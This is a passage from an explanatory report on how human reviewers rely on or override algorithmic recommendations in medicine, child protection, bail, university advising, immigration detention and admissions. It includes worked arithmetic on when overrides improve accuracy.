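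Of the cancers the AI missed, readers detected a median of 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when using the AI. Because readers had the skill to find many of these cancers alone, this is stronger evidence of automation bias than a comparison of their performance with right and wrong advice. However, the study was small and the AI's errors were unusually frequent.

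### Reviewers who rely too little

In other experiments, reviewers ignored good advice. For *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15.5 years' experience, to judge 24 images of skin lesions. Each dermatologist placed a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider. The researchers told them the AI was 80 per cent accurate and had it give wrong ratings for five images.

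The researchers measured how far each dermatologist moved towards the AI's rating:

weight of advice = (second rating − first rating) ÷ (AI's rating − first rating).

For example, a dermatologist who starts at 30, sees an AI rating of 80 and moves to 35 has given the advice a weight of 0.1. The average weight was roughly 0.1 whether the advice was right or wrong, though slightly higher when it was right. As a result, the share of images the dermatologists got right rose only from 64 per cent to 65 per cent after they saw the AI's ratings. They would have been right on 79 per cent if they had adopted its answer every time.

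In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of these, or 10 per cent. In another 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487, or 86 per cent. Judged by outcome, under-reliance was therefore much more common than over-reliance. However, the researchers counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of the "wrong" first answers were expressions of doubt.

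The dermatologists had only the images, not biopsies, so they could not prove an AI rating wrong. Their own first answer was right on about half of the images the AI got wrong, so they often had some evidence against its rating. They knew the AI's overall accuracy, which should have made them take it seriously, but they did not know their own. A dermatologist who believed she was right 90 per cent of the time would have been sensible, given that belief, to keep her answer. Whether she under-relied in the evidential sense depends on whether she had good grounds for the belief.

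More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, but specialists are sometimes more willing to accept its advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), dermatologists looking for melanoma changed their answer in 46 per cent of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. General practitioners may be more likely to accept an AI's diagnosis. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study of 50 GPs who assessed skin lesions, only 10 per cent correctly disagreed when the AI was wrong. GPs who knew more about dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice.

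Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the reluctance to use algorithms. In the best-known study, *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model and human judgement as the basis for a forecast. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. It is reasonable to trust a model less after seeing it fail, but these people judged it more harshly than a human who made more mistakes.

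In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that laypeople often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. According to a review by Beck and colleagues, task difficulty and knowledge of AI affect whether people lean towards algorithm aversion or automation bias.

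*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) attributes over-reliance to missing the system's errors, and under-reliance to trusting one's own training and colleagues more than the system. It treats over-reliance as more serious in health care because being conservative is usually safe. This may be true when the system recommends a drug, but a dermatologist who rejects a correct warning of melanoma is not being conservative, because she may leave a cancer untreated.

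### Rates in ordinary work

Experiments cannot show how often reviewers over-rely in ordinary work, partly because researchers include so many AI errors. The AI was wrong in 30 per cent of the last 40 mammograms that Dratsch and colleagues used, and in more than half of Choudhury and colleagues' cases. People who see that many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be of a good tool, and may also find errors more easily because they are common. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. But reviewers may be more careful with real patients than in an experiment.

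Counting accepted and rejected recommendations also leaves out much of what reviewers do. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust and reliance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. Choudhury and colleagues cite earlier work by Sivaraman in which intensive care clinicians often accepted part of an AI's treatment advice, rejected another part, or waited before acting. No one can tell whether the breast and bone-age radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' field study were under-relying on their tools or judging well when they set the output aside.

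Even a reliable estimate of how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations would not show whether they should override the system more often. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers respond as Choudhury and colleagues' participants did, accepting half of the wrong recommendations and rejecting about 16 per cent of the right ones. They would reject 25 wrong recommendations and about 156 right ones. The participants' ability to tell good advice from bad helped when the system was wrong half the time, but the same ability would probably do harm with a system that was wrong one time in twenty.

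## When overriding the AI improves decisions

A corrective override replaces a wrong recommendation with a right decision, and a mistaken override does the reverse. When there are only two possible answers, every override is either corrective or mistaken. Review then makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces.

### The break-even point

Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of its 50 errors, or 20 cases. If she also overrides 4 per cent of its 950 right answers, she introduces 38 new errors, and accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 93.2 per cent. Accuracy falls even though she is ten times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, because the AI gives 19 times as many right answers as wrong ones.

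Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *m* the share of its right answers that she mistakenly overrides. Then:

change in accuracy = *c*(1 − *a*) − *ma*.

Review breaks even when *m* = *c*(1 − *a*) ÷ *a*. For the reviewer in the example, that is 20 ÷ 950, or about 2.1 per cent. Review improves decisions when *c* ÷ *m* exceeds *a* ÷ (1 − *a*), the odds that the AI is right. Here those odds are 19 to 1, the same odds that a reviewer's evidence had to exceed in the earlier example of a single disagreement.

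The threshold tightens as the AI improves. The table assumes that the reviewer always catches 40 per cent of the errors.

| AI's accuracy alone | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Break-even rate of mistaken overrides | Accuracy if she overrides 4% of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 10% | 84.8% |
| 90% | 40 | 4.4% | 90.4% |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1% | 93.2% |
| 98% | 8 | 0.8% | 94.9% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.4% | 95.4% |

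The same reviewer, working in the same way, clearly improves the weakest system's decisions and worsens those of the three best. An organisation that buys a better tool may therefore make a useful reviewer harmful without noticing. Her effect on the better systems may be even worse than the table shows, since the errors they still make could be harder to spot.

Two things can shift the break-even point. If there are more than two possible answers, as with bone age, a reviewer may replace a wrong answer with another wrong one, so she corrects fewer errors than she detects. Errors also differ in seriousness. If each error she corrects is twice as serious as each one she introduces, her 20 corrections count as 40 and slightly outweigh the 38 new errors.

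Few workplaces can do this calculation, because they would have to know the right answer in every case, including those where nobody objected to the AI. Researchers have had to find situations where they can do part of the calculation.

### Wrong scores on the Allegheny hotline

A technical fault in Allegheny County's child-protection tool created one such situation. From the tool's launch in August 2016 until February 2019, the fault corrupted some of the information the tool used. Most often, a database query returned zero when the family's record contained something else, so a family with a long history could appear to have little or none. The hotline workers, called screeners, did not know about the fault, but they could open the records themselves and see the correct information.

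In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) asked whether the screeners had overridden the scores that were wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova then extended the analysis in a longer paper with the same main title, which covers 10,946 reports from after the tool's launch and 12,680 from before it, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. The researchers recalculated each score from the correct data and compared this "assessed" score with the one the screener had seen. The two were usually equal or close.

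Among families with the same assessed score, screeners investigated more often when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. If they had simply followed the display, they would have investigated less often when it was too low. After adjustment for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for families whose displayed scores were too low. Once investigated, these families also had about 2.8 times the odds of being offered services or having an earlier case reopened, which suggests that the investigations were warranted.

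Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. The tool flagged any report in which a child's predicted risk of entering foster care scored 18 or more out of 20, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged report. The fault produced 41 mistaken flags. Screeners tended to investigate these families more often, and the investigations led to services less often, although 41 cases are too few to be sure of either pattern. Fogliato and colleagues read this as a hint of automation bias. When a flag was wrongly missing, screeners still investigated high-risk families at about the same rate as when it appeared.

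A screener who ignored the tool would also have seemed to correct its errors. Fogliato and his co-authors respond that decisions changed after the launch. The share of reports investigated rose from 65 to 77 per cent among those that deserved a flag, and fell from 61 to 49 per cent among the rest. The flags cannot explain all of this change, because the fault hid many of them. The researchers suggest that most families whose flags were hidden still had fairly high scores, and that the tool may also have led screeners to pay more attention to family histories.

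More seriously, the fault did not affect families at random. Families whose scores came out too low may have been at greater risk than other families with the same assessed score, in ways that neither score captured. That would explain some of the extra investigations and the services that followed. The comparison is good evidence that screeners did not follow the scores blindly, but weaker evidence of how many errors they could catch.

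The study also provides only half of what the break-even calculation needs, because the researchers could identify scores that the fault had made wrong but could not tell how often screeners mistakenly rejected sound ones. The screeners also had something close to an independent check on this error, since they could open the true records in a few clicks. The finding supports giving reviewers access to the data behind a score more strongly than it supports trusting their intuition.

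Fogliato and his co-authors wondered whether the screeners did well because many of them had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) tested this in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had worked on the hotline before and after the tool's launch, 16 junior ones, who started after it, and 49 temporary ones. Unlike the earlier analysis, theirs compared reports with the same displayed score. When no flag appeared, senior screeners were 14 percentage points more likely to investigate if the score was too low than if it was correct. The figures for junior and temporary screeners were 15 and 14 points, so experience made no detectable difference. Screeners probably only had to read the file to correct for the wrong score, and a newcomer can do that.

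Experience did affect how screeners used the scores in general. Each extra point on the 20-point scale raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points for a senior screener and 1.1 for a junior one. Senior screeners also investigated more reports at almost every score. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable record of which children were being mistreated, so they do not say which group decided better. They again found that scores that were too high were harder to correct. Screeners investigated families whose scores were too high about as often as families whose equally high scores were right. The screeners may have missed the errors, or preferred an unnecessary investigation to a missed case of neglect.

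Judges in Maryland leaned the opposite way in a study by Bushway and colleagues (2012), which Fogliato and his co-authors describe. Some recommended sentences were wrong because people had miscalculated them. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high. Reviewers may therefore resist errors in one direction and accept them in the other.

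### Bail judges and the algorithm

A judge's overrides are harder to assess than a screener's response to a known fault, because nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates this using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain.

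A judge may override an algorithm because she is more lenient or stricter than its designers, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. Only the disagreement about risk tests her skill as a forecaster. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 85 per cent of defendants, the benchmark was to release the 85 per cent with the lowest risk scores:

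effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among those she released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released at the same rate.

"Misconduct" here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new offence before the case ends. With the release rate fixed, a judge who detains someone the algorithm would release must release someone it would detain. Her overrides reduce misconduct only if the people she detains are riskier than the people she releases in their place.

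Court records give the misconduct rate for the people each judge released. The rate under the algorithm's decisions is harder to measure, because some of the people it would have released were in jail. The researchers used the court's rota, which assigned defendants in the same shift and period to judges largely by chance, so every judge dealt with a similar mix of people. But some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, while others released fewer.

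For each risk score, the researchers took the defendants who scored at or below it and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released. They fitted a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate the misconduct rate if every judge had released the whole group. The estimate was 13.8 per cent for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7 per cent for all defendants. Repeating this at different scores allowed them to work out how the algorithm would have done at any judge's release rate. Without the random assignment, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0 to 98 per cent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

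An estimated 90 per cent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, but this estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points compared with 6 for the 90 per cent.

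The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct. If the judges had released everybody, the expected rate was lower, at 14.7 per cent, but the total number of incidents would have risen because more people would have been free. These rates imply that about 9 per cent (with a wide margin of error) of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. On these estimates, the people the judges detained were, if anything, safer than those they released.

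Some judges may have had aims other than a low misconduct rate. In this court, the law required them to consider only misconduct, but they might have cared more about violence than about missed hearings. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they separated defendants by race, age, education level or charge, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse in every group. A judge who made allowances for a defendant's job or family could still look less skilled than she was, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole result.

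### The judges who did better

The remaining 10 per cent of the 62 judges, about six people, had lower misconduct rates than the algorithm at the same release rate. The estimates were too noisy to identify exactly which judges these were. But luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half.

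To find out how the better judges differed, the researchers divided all 62 into a group that probably did worse than the algorithm and a group with a better chance of beating it. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. They did not differ significantly in years of experience, political affiliation or legal training. Police work was the only background that mattered, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

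Both groups of judges also weighed the information available to the algorithm, such as age and criminal record, in much the same way. The researchers showed this by training a model to predict each group's release decisions from that information alone. The two models' decisions would have led to nearly identical misconduct rates, both slightly higher than the algorithm's. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they must have used helpful information that the model lacked. The other judges had the same kinds of private information, but it made their decisions less accurate than their model's.

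Some of this information was in the report that judges received with the scores. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct. They set money bail more often, while the better judges more often used supervision and drug and alcohol conditions. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and money.

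The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. This produced no detectable reduction in misconduct. The better judges' release rates hardly changed after such cases.

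Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and it cannot show that a weaker judge would improve by copying a better one. It does show why having information the system lacks is not enough to justify a reviewer's overrides, since the reviewer also has to know which of that information matters.

### What college advisers knew

Advisers at Georgia State University had much more private information than the bail judges. In a randomised trial that began there in 2016, some new students received intensive advising, supported by an algorithm that estimated their academic risk. After six years, their graduation rate was 7 per cent higher than that of students with ordinary advising. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) used records of the advisers' meetings to study how much of their work relied on information that an algorithm could not have had.

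For the statistical test, the researchers paired students whose university records were nearly identical, ignoring race and ethnicity, which the university's warning systems do not use. They then repeatedly and randomly swapped the advisers' actions within the pairs. If the advisers had relied only on the records and their actions had no effect, it should not matter which student in a pair received a given piece of advice, and the real pattern of advice should predict students' grades, or whether they stayed enrolled, no better than the swapped patterns do.

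Five of the 20 types of action did not fit that assumption. They made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the data, which is the basis for the headline estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were "plausibly" based on outside knowledge. Because the estimate counts every action of those five types, it is closer to an upper limit for these types than to a count of expert decisions.

Three of the five actions were associated with worse results. For example, students whom an adviser told to change their timetable were less likely to get high grades that term. The advice may have been bad, or the advisers may have noticed which students were in trouble. Schechtman and her co-authors prove that data of this kind cannot show which explanation is right, so they turned to the advisers' notes, which support the second. One student, who had lost a place on several courses over unpaid fees, had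 not attended all term and had no books. Another had no permanent home. For a student whose health condition made walking difficult, an adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together.

The notes also show a flaw in the test. Some students asked for help with next term's timetable, and those students probably intended to come back anyway. This may be why timetable advice predicted that students would stay enrolled.

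The study by Schechtman and colleagues is good evidence that advisers used private information, and it makes it plausible that this helped. But the researchers did not have the algorithm's risk scores, so they could not tell when an adviser had departed from one or whether she was right to. The trial also cannot isolate the effect of corrective overrides, because the programme combined the algorithm with more attention for students. Each adviser had about 150 students, half the university's usual number.

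### Experiments on working with AI

Experimenters know the right answers, so they can count corrective and mistaken overrides directly. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) describes an online experiment in which 292 people made predictions with advice from either an algorithm or another participant. Some had to accept the advice, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm over an equally accurate human 66 per cent of the time, and being able to adjust its advice raised this by 7 percentage points.

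In Sele and Chugunova's study, participants' adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall. Participants were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, which is when intervening would have been most useful. They were not experts reviewing cases in their own field. Sele and Chugunova say the result of human review probably depends on the system's reliability, the reviewer's expertise, and whether the reviewer can see and understand the data behind a recommendation.

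A reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer and the AI together outperform the AI alone. Researchers use a slightly stricter standard called complementarity, which requires the pair to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for it in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Across 370 comparisons from these experiments, the human-AI combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

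Combinations of people and AI tended to do badly at making decisions and better at creating content. They also tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. The odds that this AI was right were only 2.7 to 1, so its users could have improved on it by being three times as likely to reject its wrong answers as its right ones, but they were less selective than that.

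In an experiment on identifying birds from photographs, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and people alone 81 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to accept help with it.

These experiments tested systems from 2023 or earlier. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so a larger share of decisions is probably now of the kind where Vaccaro and colleagues found losses. Their result is an average, though, and the bail study shows that a court looking only at the average would fail to identify its best judges.

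### Why the findings differ

The reviewers in these studies had very different amounts of private information. A call to the Allegheny hotline takes about half an hour, and the screener can then search hundreds of items in the county's records. The Georgia State advisers held more than 5,000 meetings with about 500 students. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, from a short report. The hearing took place by video, generally lasted less than five minutes, and seldom included questions from the judge. These judges had little to add to the scores, and their poor results may not carry over to a court where judges hear more.

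Angelova and colleagues cite two other studies that fit this explanation. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do. This may be because doctors know more about when a guideline does not apply to them.

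Feedback probably matters too, though none of these studies tested its effect directly. An adviser who recommends a lighter timetable sees the student again and learns how the term went. A bail judge hears about the people she released but never learns which of those she detained should have been released. With such limited feedback, experience need not improve a judge's skill, and in the bail study it did not. The weaker judges' reaction to a stranger's violent crime is what one would expect when the most vivid feedback is also the least informative.

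The effect of overriding also depends on which cases reviewers choose. The reviewer at the start of this section lowered accuracy from 95 to 93.2 per cent by correcting 20 errors and spoiling 38 right answers. Suppose that half of the AI's 50 errors fall in a group of 100 unusual cases. If she overrides only in that group, at the same rates as before, she corrects 10 of the 25 errors there and spoils 3 of the 75 right answers. Accuracy rises to 95.7 per cent. Her overrides in the other 900 cases caused the whole loss of accuracy, because they corrected 10 errors but spoiled 35 right answers. The scoring fault in Allegheny created a similar group, because it had the greatest effect where a family's file and its score plainly did not match. The bail judges had no such signal, and they overrode more than half of all recommendations to detain.

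Finally, the studies use different definitions of error. In Allegheny, a score was wrong if it differed from what the same model would have produced with the right data, though even the corrected score could be a poor guide to whether a child was safe. In the bail study, a release was a mistake if the defendant missed court or was arrested. Other decisions, such as university admissions, have no agreed right answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a selective American university that scored 19,545 applications. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but which score the officers saw hardly affected an applicant's chance of admission.

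This protected applicants from an arbitrary choice of model. It would also have limited the benefit of a good score, since officers who give little weight to a misleading score may do the same with an informative one. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the officers chose the right students, because a university wants several things from a class and no later outcome shows whether it chose well.

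Stevenson and Doleac found that after Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. If the aim is to predict new crimes, many of those overrides were probably mistakes. But sentencing judges, unlike those who set bail, may pursue several aims at once. A judge who thinks young people deserve lighter punishment can accept the prediction and still have a reason to be lenient.

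## Whether the automated report is secondary to human judgement

An automated report can be secondary to human judgement in at least four senses, and a report that is secondary in one sense may still determine the decision. A judge who reads a risk score and then, for reasons of her own, shows leniency to a young defendant seems to treat the score as secondary. Organisations usually describe their AI tools in this way, as support for human decisions.

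### Four senses of "secondary"

An automated report is secondary in authority if a reviewer can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. It is secondary in order if she forms her own judgement before seeing it. It is secondary in weight if it counts for less than her own judgement in the final decision, and secondary in effect if she would have made the same decision without it.

Authority is the easiest of these to arrange, because an organisation can create it by writing a rule. Advisers in Poland's job centres had authority to change the categories an algorithm assigned, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they changed fewer than one in a hundred. An adviser might open a file with the category already filled in, read the first page and approve it, when working alone she would have chosen a category that came with more help. She would have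 had the final say, but the algorithm's answer would have determined the outcome.

A reviewer who forms a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation may still defer to it afterwards. Lebovitz and colleagues observed chest radiologists who always read the scan before opening the tool's output, but regularly changed their diagnoses after seeing it.

The weight a reviewer gives a score also does not determine whether it changes her decision. Suppose a caseworker rates a child's risk from 0 to 100 and investigates at 50 or above. She starts at 48, sees a score of 80 and moves a tenth of the way towards it, to 51.2. She gave the score little weight, but it caused an investigation. If she had started at 90, seen a score of 60 and adopted it outright, she would have given the score full weight but investigated either way.

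### Measuring the weight of a report

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from her first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between them. If her first estimate is 40, the advice is 80 and her final estimate is 50, she has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, so the weight is 0.25. By this measure, a report is secondary to her judgement if its weight is below 0.5, where her final estimate would be halfway between the two. The weight was about 0.1 for the dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues tested.

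Giving the AI's advice a low weight is sometimes a mistake. If the reviewer's and the AI's estimates are both right on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of *h*² ÷ (*h*² + *a*²), where *h* is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the reviewer's errors and *a* is that of the AI's. A reviewer whose errors are typically twice as large as the AI's should therefore give its advice a weight of 0.8, and her estimates would be less accurate if she treated the report as secondary.

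We can't calculate how much weight a reviewer gave to advice without knowing their first estimate, which many workplaces never record. If a file shows only advice of 80 and a final answer of 50, the reviewer may have started at 50 and ignored the advice, started at 40 and given it a weight of 0.25, or started at 20 and moved halfway to 80. If the final answer is also 80, the reviewer may have deferred to the advice or already settled on 80 before seeing it.

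Guo and colleagues defined a reliance level that also works for yes-or-no decisions, but it too requires the reviewer's first answer, and an approval rate is a poor substitute. In the earlier example, the AI is right 95 per cent of the time and the reviewer 80 per cent, so working separately they would agree in 77 cases out of 100. If the reviewer approves 98 of the AI's answers and rejects only answers she disagreed with, she gave way in 21 of their 23 disagreements. Another reviewer, who would have agreed with the AI in 97 cases anyway, gave way only once to reach the same 98 approvals. An auditor who sees only the approvals can't tell which reviewer gave way more often, or how often the Polish advisers did.

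Even without knowing what reviewers judged before seeing a report, researchers can estimate the report's effect over many decisions by comparing them with similar cases in which reviewers saw a different report or none.

### Caseworkers who explained the score away

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) gives a direct view of what reviewers do with a score. It uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment and decided which to investigate. The county's tool used 460 items from child-protection and welfare records to score, from 1 to 20, a child's risk of removal from home within two years. The county randomly assigned teams to see the scores or not.

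The tool's score was secondary to the team's judgement in both authority and order. Each team first reviewed the family's history and the new report and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the tool then opened the score and were supposed to factor it into the final decision. The whole process took about 12 minutes per report on average.

The tool's score usually carried little weight. When it matched a team's decision, the caseworkers noted this and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that agreed with them. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated the caseworkers, one of whom called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the predicted percentage of children at each score who would be removed from home, which could have helped them interpret the 12, but the teams discussed only the score. The percentage would have been useful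 at the top of the scale too, since even a score of 20 meant a 35 per cent chance of removal.

The teams paid more attention to very high and very low scores. If a score contradicted their decision, they usually looked for a fault in the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's past or particular risk factors, such as alcohol, or that it lacked facts about the family's situation. One team dismissed a report despite a score of 19 because the concerns were "from the past" and the county had already investigated them.

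Some of these explanations were sound. For example, the tool did not use the report under discussion, so it could not account for a child's injury the week before. Others were guesses, some of them wrong. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, for example, but the tool did not use criminal records. Because caseworkers looked for faults only in scores they disagreed with, even their sound explanations are weak evidence that those scores were less reliable than the ones they accepted.

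Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, and both scores made the caseworkers more cautious. In one, a team had dismissed an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, the team reconsidered cuts on the child that nobody could rule out as a sign of abuse. In the other, a team had dismissed an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case.

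Across the 207 reports, scores and decisions showed no significant association. This is surprising, because even a score that nobody looked at should match people's decisions to some extent if both reflect the same danger. The caseworkers were probably judging instead whether the new allegation needed immediate action. They also knew researchers would study the recordings, and the tool was new to them. In the wider trial, teams with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, so the tool may have had an effect too small to detect in this sample.

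### Bail judges who followed advice

Reports can have much more influence when they propose an action. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in how judges in Kentucky set bail. Within a day of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer phoned a judge with the facts of the case. The officer could also mention whether a points-based checklist rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new state law recommended "lenient bail", meaning release without having to post money, for everyone with a low or moderate rating. The checklist stayed the same. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

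Albright compared defendants who now had a recommendation with high-risk defendants, who did not, in about 131,000 cases. Lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent for the low and moderate groups. However, the law also made it mandatory for judges to consider the ratings, which some may not have been doing. Albright estimated that judges had already used the ratings in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright attributed a rise of 30 to 40 per cent to the recommendation alone in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. These are relative increases, so a 30 per cent rise would take lenient decisions from 20 in every hundred to 26.

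If the recommendation mattered only as information about risk, it should have changed nothing for judges who already knew the rating. Albright suggests that it reduced the blame they expected if a released defendant went on to offend. In a simple model of this, a judge demands money bail when

chance of misconduct × its cost to her > chance of detention × its cost to her.

Suppose a defendant has a 10 per cent chance of misconduct, which would bring the judge 100 units of blame, so her expected loss from leniency is 10 units. Money bail has a 50 per cent chance of keeping him in jail, which would be a loss to her of 16 units, so her expected loss from money bail is 8 units and she sets it. If a recommendation to be lenient cuts the blame for misconduct to 70 units, her expected loss from leniency falls to 7 units and she releases him without money bail, even though her estimate of his risk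 has not changed.

People charged with minor offences who had none of the checklist's risk factors were obviously low-risk, so judges learned nothing new about them from the rating. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group. The results fit Albright's account, but judges may instead have followed the recommendation because the legislature had made it and they thought they ought to respect its wishes. Either way, the recommendation changed many of the judges' decisions even though they kept their authority.

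Under the new law, 90 per cent of defendants qualified for a recommendation of leniency, but judges had previously been lenient in only 32 per cent of cases. The legislature chose to recommend leniency for checklist scores below 14, whereas a threshold of 4 would have matched the judges' existing practice. The same predictions could have supported either threshold, so the choice was one of policy. An earlier paper by Albright, which Lee and colleagues describe, found that judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

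### Immigration officers and a tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its tool's advice in the opposite direction. ICE officers decide whether to detain people who may face deportation, using a tool that scores danger and flight risk. The tool could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor until 5 June 2017, when ICE removed the recommendation to release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and after that date and found that releases fell from about 10 per cent of decisions to about 5 per cent.

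Before the change, officers did not simply obey the tool. They overrode well over half of its recommendations to release, but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. ICE also cut the share of cases that the tool referred to supervisors by two-thirds, so the tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman found that officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before. When they ordered a release, their supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

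An officer does not have the final say if her supervisor can reverse her, even if the form lets her reject the tool's advice. Hausman suggests that this lack of independence may explain why ICE officers followed recommendations to detain much more closely than bail judges do. ICE's change to the tool's flight-risk scores on the same day may have caused some of the fall in releases, but Hausman could not separate the effects of the two changes. Officers' decisions also influenced the software. They had begun to reject more recommendations to release in February 2017, soon after a new president took office, and the software then made their stricter practice the rule.

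### Admissions officers and an arbitrary score

The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues asked a narrower question, which is how far the chance choice between two models' scores affects an applicant's prospects. They call this "algorithmic sensitivity" and define it as

Pr(admitted, if officers see the higher score) − Pr(admitted, if they see the lower score).

The two models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. The university admitted about 4.4 per cent of these applicants when the higher score was displayed and 4.0 per cent when the lower score was displayed. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The margin of error rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but an effect of that size would still mean about a quarter more admissions because so few applicants get in.

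Applicants with high scores were much more likely to be admitted, whichever model produced the score. But the developers had trained both models to predict whom the university would admit, so the scores would have matched the decisions even if nobody had read them. Only the random choice between two scores makes it possible to tell whether the scores influenced the decisions.

Officers in this experiment saw the score alongside the application, so it was not secondary in the sense of coming later. They may have given it little weight, or relied on it but treated a difference of a point or two as unimportant. Lee and colleagues could not distinguish these possibilities. They also varied only which score officers saw, so their result does not show what the officers would have decided without one.

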